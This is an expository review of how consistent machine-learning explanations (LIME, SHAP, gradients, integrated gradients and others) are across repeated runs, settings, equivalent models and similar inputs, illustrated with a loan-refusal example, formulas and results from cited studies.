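# Consistency of model explanations across repeated runs, settings, equivalent models and similar inputs

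## What an explainer is and what "consistent" can mean

Many machine-learning models predict well but are too complex for anyone to tell from their inner workings why they made a particular prediction. An explainer is a procedure that tries to supply the reasons. It takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns an explanation. This can be a rule, a piece of text, a set of similar cases or, most commonly, a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. People who rely on explanations want them to be consistent, meaning roughly that an explanation should not change when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers disagree about what counts as relevant, and they use "consistency" for several properties that an explainer can have or lack independently.

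Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application. The bank runs an explainer, which gives its highest score to the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and the bank cites that ratio in the refusal letter. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. They work at a lender, Discover Financial Services, and present feature attribution as one way to find the factor that contributed most.

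Now suppose that a clerk runs the explainer again the next morning, on the same model and the same application, and the highest score goes to a short credit history. The application is still refused, but the stated reason has changed, so the applicant is likely to wait instead of paying down debt. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, ask that a list of features for a loan applicant contain no false positives, so that acting on a listed feature changes the output. Both letters might pass that test, since a refusal can have more than one remedy, but the applicant gets only one letter, and which one depends on chance.

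### One argument at a time

Subhash and colleagues write the explanation of a prediction as E(f, x), where *f* is the model and *x* the input. This notation can't represent what happened to the clerk, who changed neither, so it needs two more arguments. The settings *h* are the values that the user of an explainer must choose, such as a sample size or a reference input. The random seed *s* fixes the explainer's random draws. An explanation is then E(f, x; h, s), and changing one argument while holding the other three fixed gives four separate consistency requirements.

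| What changes | The demand | What it limits or requires |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | E(f, x; h, s) ≈ E(f, x; h, s′) | Low run-to-run variance |
| A setting | E(f, x; h, s) ≈ E(f, x; h′, s), for any reasonable h′ | Low setting sensitivity |
| The model | E(f, x; h, s) = E(g, x; h, s), if *f* and *g* give the same output for every possible input | Implementation invariance |
| The input | E(f, x; h, s) ≈ E(f, x′; h, s), if x′ is close to *x* | Continuity |

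The clerk's case fails the demand on seeds. This failure is the hardest of the four to excuse, because the difference between the two letters carries no information about the model or the applicant. Differences between settings are easier to defend. If the bank compares the applicant first with the average customer and then with the ideal customer, it has asked two questions, and two different answers may both be right. A failure of continuity can also be justified, because when a small change in the application changes the model's output a lot, a faithful explanation may have to change too. The demand on models can be stricter or looser, depending on whether the two models must match on every possible input, only on the available data, or only in overall accuracy.

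In practice the arguments are harder to separate than in the table. Suppose an explainer draws random samples and the user raises their number from 1,000 to 2,000. Even with the same seed, the draws will not be the same, so part of any difference between the two explanations is sampling noise. Measuring a random explainer's sensitivity to a setting therefore requires either measuring its run-to-run variance first or averaging over many seeds at each setting.

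An explainer that gave debt as the reason in every letter, regardless of the applicant, would meet all four consistency requirements. So none of these requirements can be used to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reaches its output.

### The explainers that recur

Most of the evidence on the consistency of feature attributions concerns seven explainers. They differ in which settings they have and in whether they use random numbers.

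The simplest explainer for a neural network is the gradient, the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ of the model's output with respect to each feature at a given input. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For an image, the derivatives can be plotted pixel by pixel as a heatmap, often called a saliency map. The gradient involves no random draws and almost no settings, but the model must be differentiable. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. For such models, *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes fitting a smooth classifier that mimics the original and differentiating that instead.

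Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, these products are the terms of the sum. The method implicitly uses zero as its reference point, so a feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, however steeply the output depends on it.

In deep networks, the gradient can differ sharply between one input and its neighbour. To address this, SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and averages the gradients at those copies. The user chooses the number of copies and the strength of the noise.

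Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, an average customer or a row of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. Integrated gradients can give a feature credit even where the plain gradient is zero. Suppose a credit score rises one point per thousand dollars of income up to 50 thousand and stays flat after that. For an applicant who earns 80 thousand, the plain gradient is zero, as if income did not matter. Integrated gradients give income the full 50 points from a baseline of zero income but none from a baseline of 60 thousand, so the result depends heavily on the baseline.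 Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, which is another setting.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. For an image, the user covers a square patch with a uniform colour, runs the model, records how far the output falls, then slides the patch along and repeats until it has covered the whole image. Patch size, step length and fill colour are settings, and nothing is random. Robnik-Šikonja describes a closely related method for tabular data, EXPLAIN, which hides one feature at a time by averaging the model's output over all the feature's possible values, weighted by how common they are.

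In his worked example, four features each take the value 0 or 1. The correct class depends on whether the number of ones among the first three is odd or even, and the fourth feature is irrelevant. A perfect model assigns the right class a probability of 1. Hiding any one of the first three features lowers that probability to 0.5, because the model can then only guess, while hiding the fourth leaves it unchanged. The scores are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is a sensible ranking. As Robnik-Šikonja points out, hiding one feature at a time fails when features can substitute for each other. If a bank refuses anyone who has either a low income or a recent default, and an applicant has both, hiding either one doesn't change the refusal, so both get a score of zero.

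LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. It generates random variations of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear model with few features to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME usually varies the input by switching whole segments on and off. The user chooses the number of variations, the width of the neighbourhood around the input and the number of features to keep. Because the variations are random, LIME is a standard example of an explainer that can give different explanations for the same prediction.

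Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the *n* features, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The value for feature *i* averages what the feature adds over all the sets it could join:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

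In the example of odd and even ones, knowing one or two of the three relevant features leaves the probability at 0.5, and knowing all three raises it to 1. The Shapley values divide that gain of 0.5 equally, giving each feature about 0.17. For the applicant with two disqualifying problems, low income and a default, Shapley values computed against a customer with neither problem attribute half of the rejection to each. Hiding one feature at a time attributed none of it to either.

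The sum runs over every subset of the other features, more than half a million for a model with 20 features, so most software estimates it from a random sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such tools. The user must also choose how to fill in the features that are not known. Marginal Shapley values fill them in with values from a background set of other cases, whatever the known features are. Conditional Shapley values fill them in only with what is likely given the known features. Filom and colleagues describe the marginal kind as true to the model and the conditional kind as true to the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two are equal when the features are independent of one another; otherwise they differ in general.

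Sarpong and Commey conclude from a comparison of such methods that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, because each one defines importance through choices such as references and perturbations. This affects where to draw the line between the settings *h* and the explainer E. Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 2,000 is plainly a change of setting. Switching from marginal to conditional Shapley values changes the quantity that the explainer computes, although it could be taken for a change of setting because it is a single option in the same software. A sensible convention is to call a choice a setting when no particular question the user has in mind would decide it, though baselines are hard to classify this way.

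### How to tell whether two explanations differ

Every demand in the table above, except the strict equality for equivalent models, uses ≈, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), lists the similarity measures in use. Most of those for feature attributions fall into a few families.

Distances compare the scores directly, for instance by taking the square root of the summed squared differences. Rank correlations use only the order of the features. Spearman's coefficient compares each feature's rank in the two lists, while Kendall's is based on the number of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, minus the number that do not. Both run from −1 to 1. The top-k overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scoring features that the two lists have in common.

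Here are the clerk's two runs, with invented scores.

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of debt to income | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Length of credit history | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Years in current job | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The distance between the two lists is 0.08, which is small compared with the length of either list, 0.57. The ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.98. Spearman's coefficient is only 0.5 and Kendall's 0.2, because the bottom three features have changed order and rank correlations give a swap between tiny scores the same weight as a swap between large ones. The top two features are the same in both lists but in opposite order, so the overlap is perfect for the top two and zero for the top one.

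Which of these figures matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the letter gives a single main reason, the bank has a problem that most of the measures don't detect. If it gives two reasons in no particular order, there is no problem, and a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 would wrongly suggest one. A published figure for "consistency" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and what score to expect by chance. Two random rankings of five features, for example, share 40% of their top two on average.

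Heatmaps bring difficulties of their own. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 scores, most of them often close to zero, and a rank correlation over all of them largely reflects the arbitrary order of the unimportant ones. Researchers often use the structural similarity index instead, which engineers devised to compare a compressed image with its original. It slides a small window over both heatmaps and computes, at each position,

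$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where μ is the mean brightness in a window, σ² its variance, σ with both subscripts the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable. The average over all positions is 1 for identical heatmaps. It rewards heatmaps with the same local pattern, but if the pattern moves a few pixels to the side the index can drop sharply, and so can the overlap of the top pixels. The earth mover's distance, which Dembinsky and colleagues also list, measures how much score one would have to carry how far to turn one heatmap into the other, so it treats a small shift as small.

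Scores from different explainers, or from one explainer at different settings, may also be on different scales. Distances between them are then meaningful only after rescaling, commonly to the range from 0 to 1, while rank measures need no rescaling. One can compare rules by counting the conditions they share and texts by counting the words they share, although two sentences can give the same reason in different words.

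The last choice is how to summarise similarity over many inputs. Most studies report the mean, but some report the worst case. If a bank's explainer gives the same explanation on every run for 97 of 100 applicants, its mean similarity is very high, even though the other three applicants receive letters with arbitrary reasons.

### Rival uses of the word

The term "consistency" is older than any of the explainers above. In the early 1990s, researchers tried to make neural networks intelligible by extracting if-then rules from them. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed criteria for comparing these techniques. Duch's overview *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* reproduces the list, which includes consistency as one of four aspects of the quality of extracted rules, along with accuracy, fidelity to the network, and comprehensibility.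 Dembinsky and colleagues paraphrase the consistency criterion as equivalent results under repetition, but this doesn't specify whether only the extraction is repeated or the training of the network as well.

The difference is large, since a second training usually produces a different network. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, in a 2018 book chapter whose list of properties shares several headings with the 1995 one, let the model vary. Christoph Molnar adopts their list in the chapter *Properties of Explanations* of his textbook, where consistency means how similar explanations are across models that learned the same task and make similar predictions. His example is a support vector machine (a type of classifier) and a linear regression. Molnar notes that the two models may use different features to arrive at similar predictions, in which case their explanations ought to differ, so he wants high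 consistency only where the models really rely on similar relationships. Checking that condition requires already knowing how the models work, which is what the explainer was supposed to show.

Molnar calls the other demands "stability". He defines it as the similarity of explanations for similar inputs to one model, and he names random sampling inside the explainer as one cause of low stability. This merges continuity with run-to-run variance. If LIME gives different explanations for two nearly identical applicants, we can't tell from a low stability score whether it responds too sharply to the input or would have given a different explanation for the same input. More samples would reduce the random variation but not an abrupt change caused by the difference in inputs.

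Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use the term in a third way. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reviews more than 300 papers and identifies twelve properties of a good explanation. One is consistency, summarized as the requirement that identical inputs should have identical explanations. It covers whether the explainer is deterministic and whether it is implementation-invariant, meaning that models with the same output on every input receive the same explanation. The second part compares different models, which the phrase "identical inputs" doesn't make clear. The paper also cites a looser idea, that networks of the same design trained from different random seeds should receive the same explanations when they follow the same reasoning. This is close to Molnar's meaning and includes his proviso. Similar inputs fall under a separate property, continuity.

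Dembinsky and colleagues define consistency more narrowly still, as the production of stable explanations across repeated evaluations of an identical case. They deliberately exclude agreement between models, arguing that a different model is a different thing to explain and that two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. This argument is persuasive against Molnar's version but has less force against implementation invariance, where the two models agree on every possible input. Whether their explanations could then have anything to differ about is a separate question. Dembinsky and colleagues also don't quite follow their own definition. They count sensitivity to settings as part of consistency, although a run with new settings is hardly a repeated evaluation, and their idea of continuity includes resistance to deliberate tampering with the model as well as to small changes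 in the input.

Subhash and colleagues found the same confusion over terms across the wider literature. Papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity. For example, some use "stability" or even "fidelity" for what others call robustness. Their own scheme has four broad headings: robustness (resistance to changes in the input), fidelity, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). None of these covers repeated runs on one input.

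Three further uses of the word, or of the idea, fall outside the four demands altogether.

SHAP's consistency axiom compares two models, *f* and *g*. Suppose that adding feature *i* to any set of known features raises the output of *g* by at least as much as it raises the output of *f*. The score of feature *i* for *g* must then be at least as high as its score for *f*. If the bank revises its model so that debt weighs more heavily whatever else is known, the score for debt must not fall. This rule, which game theorists call monotonicity, concerns the direction of change between models that behave differently. If feature *i* adds exactly the same amount in both models, the axiom applies in both directions and the two scores must be equal. Functionally equivalent models therefore receive equal scores, as implementation invariance requires, provided that v(S) depends only on the models' outputs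 and not on how someone built them. The axiom has no implications for seeds, settings or neighbouring inputs.

Statisticians use "consistent" in another sense, to describe an estimator that converges to the quantity it estimates as the amount of data grows. Marginal Shapley values estimated from a background sample are consistent in this sense. Filom and colleagues note that their expected squared error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. The estimates can still vary a good deal between runs at sample sizes that are practical for a bank. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, has a path-dependent variant that uses no random draws, so it returns the same numbers every time. But Filom and colleagues show that, even with very large data sets, these numbers approximate neither the marginal nor the conditional Shapley values, which are the quantities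 users are likely to take them for.

Finally, one can keep all four arguments fixed and change E itself, for example by running LIME and SHAP on the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues did this with six attribution methods on four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, lower than for the clerk's two runs above. Krishna and colleagues call this the disagreement problem. It makes choosing a method harder, but it doesn't show that any one method is inconsistent, since the methods compute different quantities. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. Dembinsky and colleagues found 19 papers that judge an explainer by how well it matches others, and they repeat a warning from the literature that methods with shared assumptions may share their errors.

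### How rarely anyone proposes a test

Few of the metrics in the same review measure consistency directly. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 for ways of scoring explanations automatically, without human judges. Of 1,459 papers, they kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and they sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Two groups measure consistency directly. One compares explanations across repeated runs and draws on 11 papers; the other varies the settings and draws on 6. One paper appears in both groups, so together they draw on 16 of the 362 papers, or about 4%. Another group, of four papers, compares explanations across models trained on the same data, but the reviewers count it only partly towards consistency. By comparison, 21 groups bear wholly or partly on fidelity.

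These figures count proposals. The reviewers dropped papers that only applied a metric someone else had introduced, so the figures don't measure how many researchers rerun their explainer before they publish. The evidence on actual practice is not encouraging. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing a new explainer supported it only with individual examples, and an example typically shows one run at one setting.

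Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the field has few consistency metrics because consistency is easy to quantify and few are needed. This is plausible for repeated runs, where one can run the explainer twenty times and the only real decision is which similarity measure to use to compare the results. Measuring consistency across settings is harder because someone must also decide which alternative settings are reasonable. An auditor who compares LIME at 500 and 1,000 samples can report a quite different sensitivity from one who compares it at 500 and 50,000, even for the same loan.

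## Repeated runs on the same model and input

When an explainer draws random numbers, a fixed model, input and choice of settings yield a whole distribution of explanations, and each run shows the user one draw from it. Write φ(s) for E(f, x; h, s) with everything except the seed held fixed. The run-to-run variance of feature *i*'s score is its variance over seeds, and the sum over all features gives a single figure for the explanation:

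$$V=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_s\bigl[\varphi_i(s)\bigr]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(s')\rVert^2$$

Here s and s′ are two independent seeds. Running the explainer several times and halving the average squared distance between pairs of runs gives an estimate of V. Rankings and rules have no variance in this sense, so for them one reports how often two runs disagree, for instance about the top feature.

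The expected squared error of one run is V, the variance across runs, plus the squared distance between the average explanation and the quantity the user wants. Several of the remedies below lower V but increase that distance.

### Explainers with and without random draws

Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values do not vary between runs. The VXAI catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, therefore treats repeated runs as necessary only for nondeterministic explainers. SmoothGrad, LIME and sampled Shapley values are nondeterministic, so they need repeated runs.

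Some explainers search for a mask, meaning a small region of an image that is enough by itself to preserve the prediction. Their results also vary between runs if the search starts from a random mask, because different starts can lead to different local optima. A longer search doesn't fix this, because it only brings each run closer to its own optimum. Two runs may find different masks that are both correct. If a photograph shows two dogs, either one can be enough for the label "dog".

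### Shapley values from random orderings

For the model f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 at the baseline, 0.1 with only x₁ switched on, 0 with only x₂ switched on, and 1.1 with both. If x₁ is switched on first, it adds 0.1 and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ is switched on first, it adds nothing and x₁ then adds 1.1. The Shapley value of each variable is its average contribution over the two orderings, so x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 0.5.

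We can estimate the same values from *m* orderings drawn at random. If x₂ comes first in a fraction *p* of them, the estimates are 0.1 + p for x₁ and 1 − p for x₂, each with a standard error of 1/(2√m). x₂ wrongly ranks above x₁ whenever *p* is below 0.45, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this.

| Random orderings | Standard error of each score | Runs with x₂ strictly on top |
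|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | under 0.1% |

With 100 orderings, another 5% of runs end in an exact tie. With 10 orderings, two independent runs produce different top features 47% of the time.

Sampling is unnecessary in this example because there are only two orderings, but with 20 features there are more than 10¹⁸. The number of samples a user needs also depends on the model. If the coefficient 0.1 were 0.01, the true gap between the two scores would be 0.01, and the same reliability would take a hundred times as many orderings.

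### Where the randomness enters LIME

LIME draws random numbers only in its first step, when it generates variations of the input. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) explains that for tabular data, these are *n* artificial points from a normal distribution fitted to the data, with the features treated as independent. The remaining steps are deterministic. LIME weights the points with a kernel, whose width sets the size of the neighbourhood, runs the model on them, selects a few features and fits the linear model. But feature selection can turn a small random difference into a large one. LIME usually selects features with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. The lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the part of the output still unexplained. When two features are nearly tied,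 the random points determine which one it adds, and later choices depend on that one. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) demonstrates this with an output that is exactly x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent features and no noise. Even with 1,000 points, about 20% of runs added x₃ before x₂.

Their main demonstration uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 cases with 30 features each. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, which classified about 95% of the test cases correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 artificial points and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed between runs.

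In a further 20 runs on one case, they computed the Jaccard index of the top-ranked features, which is the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. The average for the single top feature was 0.61, so the top feature differed in 39% of pairs of runs. The average for the top two was 1.0, so every run ranked the same two features highest, but their order varied.

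That case was worse than most. Across 50 test cases from the same data, the average for the top feature was 0.90. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 time points), the average was 0.54 for the top feature and 0.34 for the top five.

### Scoring a set of runs

Visani and colleagues propose two indices for LIME, both running from 0 to 100. The variables stability index compares the features selected in different runs. Each pair's score is the number of features the two runs share divided by the number each run selects, and the index is the average score over all pairs, expressed as a percentage. If three runs select {debt, history}, {debt, history} and {debt, income}, the pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the index is 67.

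The coefficients stability index measures how well the sizes of the effects agree across runs. Each run that selects a feature gives a 95% confidence interval for that feature's coefficient. The feature's score is the share of pairs of these intervals that overlap, and the index is the average score over features. If the intervals are accurate, more than 99% of independent pairs overlap however few points LIME draws, because drawing fewer points also widens the intervals. A high index therefore shows that the coefficients vary no more than the regression's error formula predicts, but they may still vary a lot.

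Visani and colleagues tested the indices by running LIME ten times on a credit model built from Italian loan data. With one choice of kernel width and regression penalty, the runs agreed well, but with another they produced very different explanations for the same borrower. The researchers computed the indices in about ten seconds on a laptop. They warn that runs can agree and still approximate the model poorly.

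Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use Kendall's W, a statistic for agreement among several judges. If *k* runs each rank *m* features, and Rᵢ is the sum of feature *i*'s ranks, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{k^2(m^3-m)}$$

which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the rank sums are all equal. In their worked example, three runs rank four features. The top two never move, while features three and four swap places once. The rank sums are 3, 6, 11 and 10, so W is 0.91.

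W would also be 0.91 if the top two had swapped instead, a change that matters far more to most users. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second measure. They compute the index of dispersion of each feature's ranks (the variance divided by the mean) and average these values, weighting each by the feature's share of the total importance. On this measure, where 0 is perfect consistency, the swap at the bottom scores about 0.005 and a swap at the top would score about 0.2. Both measures use ranks, so neither captures variation in scores that leaves the order unchanged.

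The most recent proposal, by Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measures how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They run an explainer 50 times to estimate the distribution of each feature's score, then measure how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold. For the two-feature model above, a normal approximation gives a separation of 0.40 with ten orderings, 0.81 with 100 and 0.999 with 1,000. If two features have equal effects, more sampling won't separate them, so a low *k* can reflect the model as well as the explainer.

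### How much SHAP varies

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other about SHAP. Conti and colleagues compared it with LIME and DiCE, an explainer that looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. On two of their four datasets, SHAP's scores were identical in all 50 runs up to rounding. On the other two, the scores varied somewhat, mostly for the less important features, but SHAP was usually at least as stable as LIME. DiCE was the least stable of the three.

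Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found far more variation. They ran SHAP five times on each prediction, keeping the trained model fixed. Their largest credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has ten features for each of 45,000 borrowers. For a neural network trained on it, 42.9% of pairs of runs gave different leading features, nearly as many as in the two-feature example with ten orderings. For 68% of the 9,000 test borrowers, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs.

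The results differ because Conti and colleagues used one background set to fill in the unknown features, while Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new background borrowers for every run. Each of their runs covered all 1,024 subsets of the ten features, so the choice of background borrowers accounts for the disagreement.

How often the leading feature changes also depends heavily on the data. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the same kind of network gave different leading features in only 4.4% and 5.9% of pairs of runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many scores in the larger dataset are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. Euclidean distance showed almost none of this instability, as practically no pair of runs was further apart than the reference level Hwang and colleagues had computed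 for randomly generated scores.

By 2026 there is little doubt that rerunning an explainer that uses sampling can change the main reason given for a decision. The operator of a particular deployment has to measure how often that happens there. Some new work doesn't isolate the effect of reruns. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and Ye, 2026) also treats scores as distributions and rewards features for being both strong and stable, but the variation it measures includes the effect of retraining the model.

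### What the remedies cost

Using more samples reduces the variation between runs, but halving the standard error takes four times the computation because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Zhao and colleagues found that LIME could use only about 100 perturbed copies of an image within a 20-second limit when explaining a large image classifier, and three runs at that size gave visibly different explanations. In Hwang and colleagues' study, a single run over the 9,000 borrowers with 100 background cases could take about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Raising the number of background cases from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%, which is still high for a sixteenfold increase.

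Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME so that the user need not guess the number of samples. Each time the lasso is about to admit a feature, S-LIME takes the two leading candidates, whose correlations with the unexplained output are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and goes on only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where σ̂² is the estimated variance, per artificial point, of the difference between them, and Z_α is the normal quantile for the chosen error rate. The factor 2 is there because the test concerns whether a second, equally noisy run would make the same choice. If the test fails, S-LIME raises *n* and starts again. A gap half as large as it needs to be calls for four times as many points.

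In the breast cancer case, with a cap of 10,000 points, all runs agreed on the top four features, and the Jaccard index for the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. The sepsis network needed a cap of 100,000. A cap is necessary because the test never succeeds when two features matter equally.

Variance reduction lowers the noise in estimates made from a given number of samples. If the user pairs every random ordering with its reverse in the two-feature model, each pair contains both possible orderings, so a single pair gives the exact values of 0.6 and 0.5. A single pair also gives exact values for any other model in which features interact at most two at a time, but interactions among three or more features leave some noise.

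KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, evaluates the model on random subsets of features and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The analogous trick here is to draw each subset along with its complement. According to Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Covert and Lee proved in 2020 that KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normal in large samples, with negligible bias. They also supplied a variance estimator, which Goldwasser and Hooker later improved. A user can therefore attach an error bar to each score without repeating the run. These error bars reflect only the random choice of subsets, so they wouldn't have included the variation that Hwang and colleagues found between backgrounds.

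Choosing background cases more carefully helps less reliably. Hwang and colleagues tried a method called compress then explain, which picks cases that together resemble the full data. With it, disagreement about the leading feature fell from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs on the large credit dataset but rose slightly on the two small datasets.

BayLIME reduces variance by adding information from outside the sample. It starts from a prior guess μ₀ at each coefficient, taken for example from explanations of similar inputs or from another explainer, and combines it with the estimate β̂ from the random points. With one feature and equal weights *w*, the result is

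$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

where λ is the number of points the prior counts for and α measures how precisely the linear model fits. Since μ₀ is the same in every run, only the second term varies. If the prior counts for twice as much as the sample, the standard deviation between runs drops to a third.

The formula implies that with no samples, BayLIME would return the prior every time, so its explanations would be perfectly consistent even though it had never queried the model. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They also tested BayLIME on two traffic-sign classifiers with planted triggers, small patterns that force a wrong answer, so that the correct explanation was known. BayLIME's explanations overlapped the true trigger slightly more than LIME's did,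 0.41 against 0.39 on one network and 0.64 against 0.60 on the other. On the first network, the prior had missed the trigger entirely but lay close to it. The result is therefore more reassuring about slightly wrong priors than about badly wrong ones.

LIME's kernel width involves a similar trade-off. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) shows that a wider kernel makes the coefficients more stable, but the linear model then fits the original model less closely around the input. The user sets a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and the software searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. In the paper's illustration, the search took 60 evaluations for one explanation.

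DLIME, which the OptiLIME paper discusses, eliminates run-to-run variance by replacing the artificial points with real training cases from the same cluster as the input. However, it may approximate the model badly where training cases are scarce.

Hwang and colleagues found that making SHAP more stable can change which features it ranks highest. Summarising the background data by 100 cluster centres made its runs agree closely. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for backgrounds drawn at random. The cluster centres define a slightly different quantity, so this isn't error in the strict sense. Still, a user who wanted the explanation relative to real borrowers would usually get the wrong top three features, and rerunning the explainer would not reveal this.

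### Reporting only what the samples support

If removing the noise is impractical, a user can still report it. Goldwasser and Hooker treat each score as an estimate with a known standard error and test which ranks are secure. An ordinary test of the top two features would be too lenient, because the top feature may have ranked first partly by chance. Their test corrects for this by conditioning on that feature having ranked first. It compares the top feature with every other feature, then the second with every feature below it, and so on until a test fails. All the ranks verified before that point are correct with probability at least 1 − α.

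They checked this on five datasets, with 50 runs on each of 30 inputs, and the error rate never exceeded α. However, the method can often verify little. For more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs, it could not verify even the top feature with α set to 5%.

Two companion algorithms keep sampling until they have verified the order of the top *K* features. Repeatedly testing the same growing sample until the test succeeds would inflate the error rate. StableSHAP avoids this by discarding a pair's samples whenever their comparison fails and drawing a larger set, whose size depends on the estimated gap between the two features. For the two-feature model, this takes about 190 samples per feature at the 5% level. SPRT-SHAP keeps its samples and uses a stricter test that stays valid at any stopping point. The test is so strict that, with α at 10%, SPRT-SHAP couldn't verify the order of the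 top five features on any of the five datasets within the sample budget.

Hwang and colleagues suggest a cruder report based on five runs. The example report is for an applicant in the German Credit dataset whom the model rates a bad risk with probability 0.94.

| Feature | Median score | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
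| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

If a feature counts as stable when it reaches the top three in at least four runs, this applicant has no stable features, while the median applicant in the dataset has three. A lender that must state its main reasons can't tell an applicant that none of them is stable, but it can use five quick runs to find the applicants whose explanations need a much larger sample.

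### Why a fixed seed doesn't help much

Most software lets the user fix the seed, so that every run repeats the same draws and V is zero by construction. There are good reasons to do this. A bank can reproduce a letter when a regulator asks about it, and a developer comparing two settings can give both the same draws. (It doesn't always work. Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP's seed for drawing subsets had no effect when the software sampled them.)

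The reason in the letter is still arbitrary when the seed is fixed. With ten orderings, 38% of seeds rank the wrong feature of the two-feature model first. Fixing the seed selects one of these outcomes, and nothing about the model or the applicant justifies choosing one seed over another. The clerk would now get the same answer every morning, but seed 8 would still give a different reason from seed 7.

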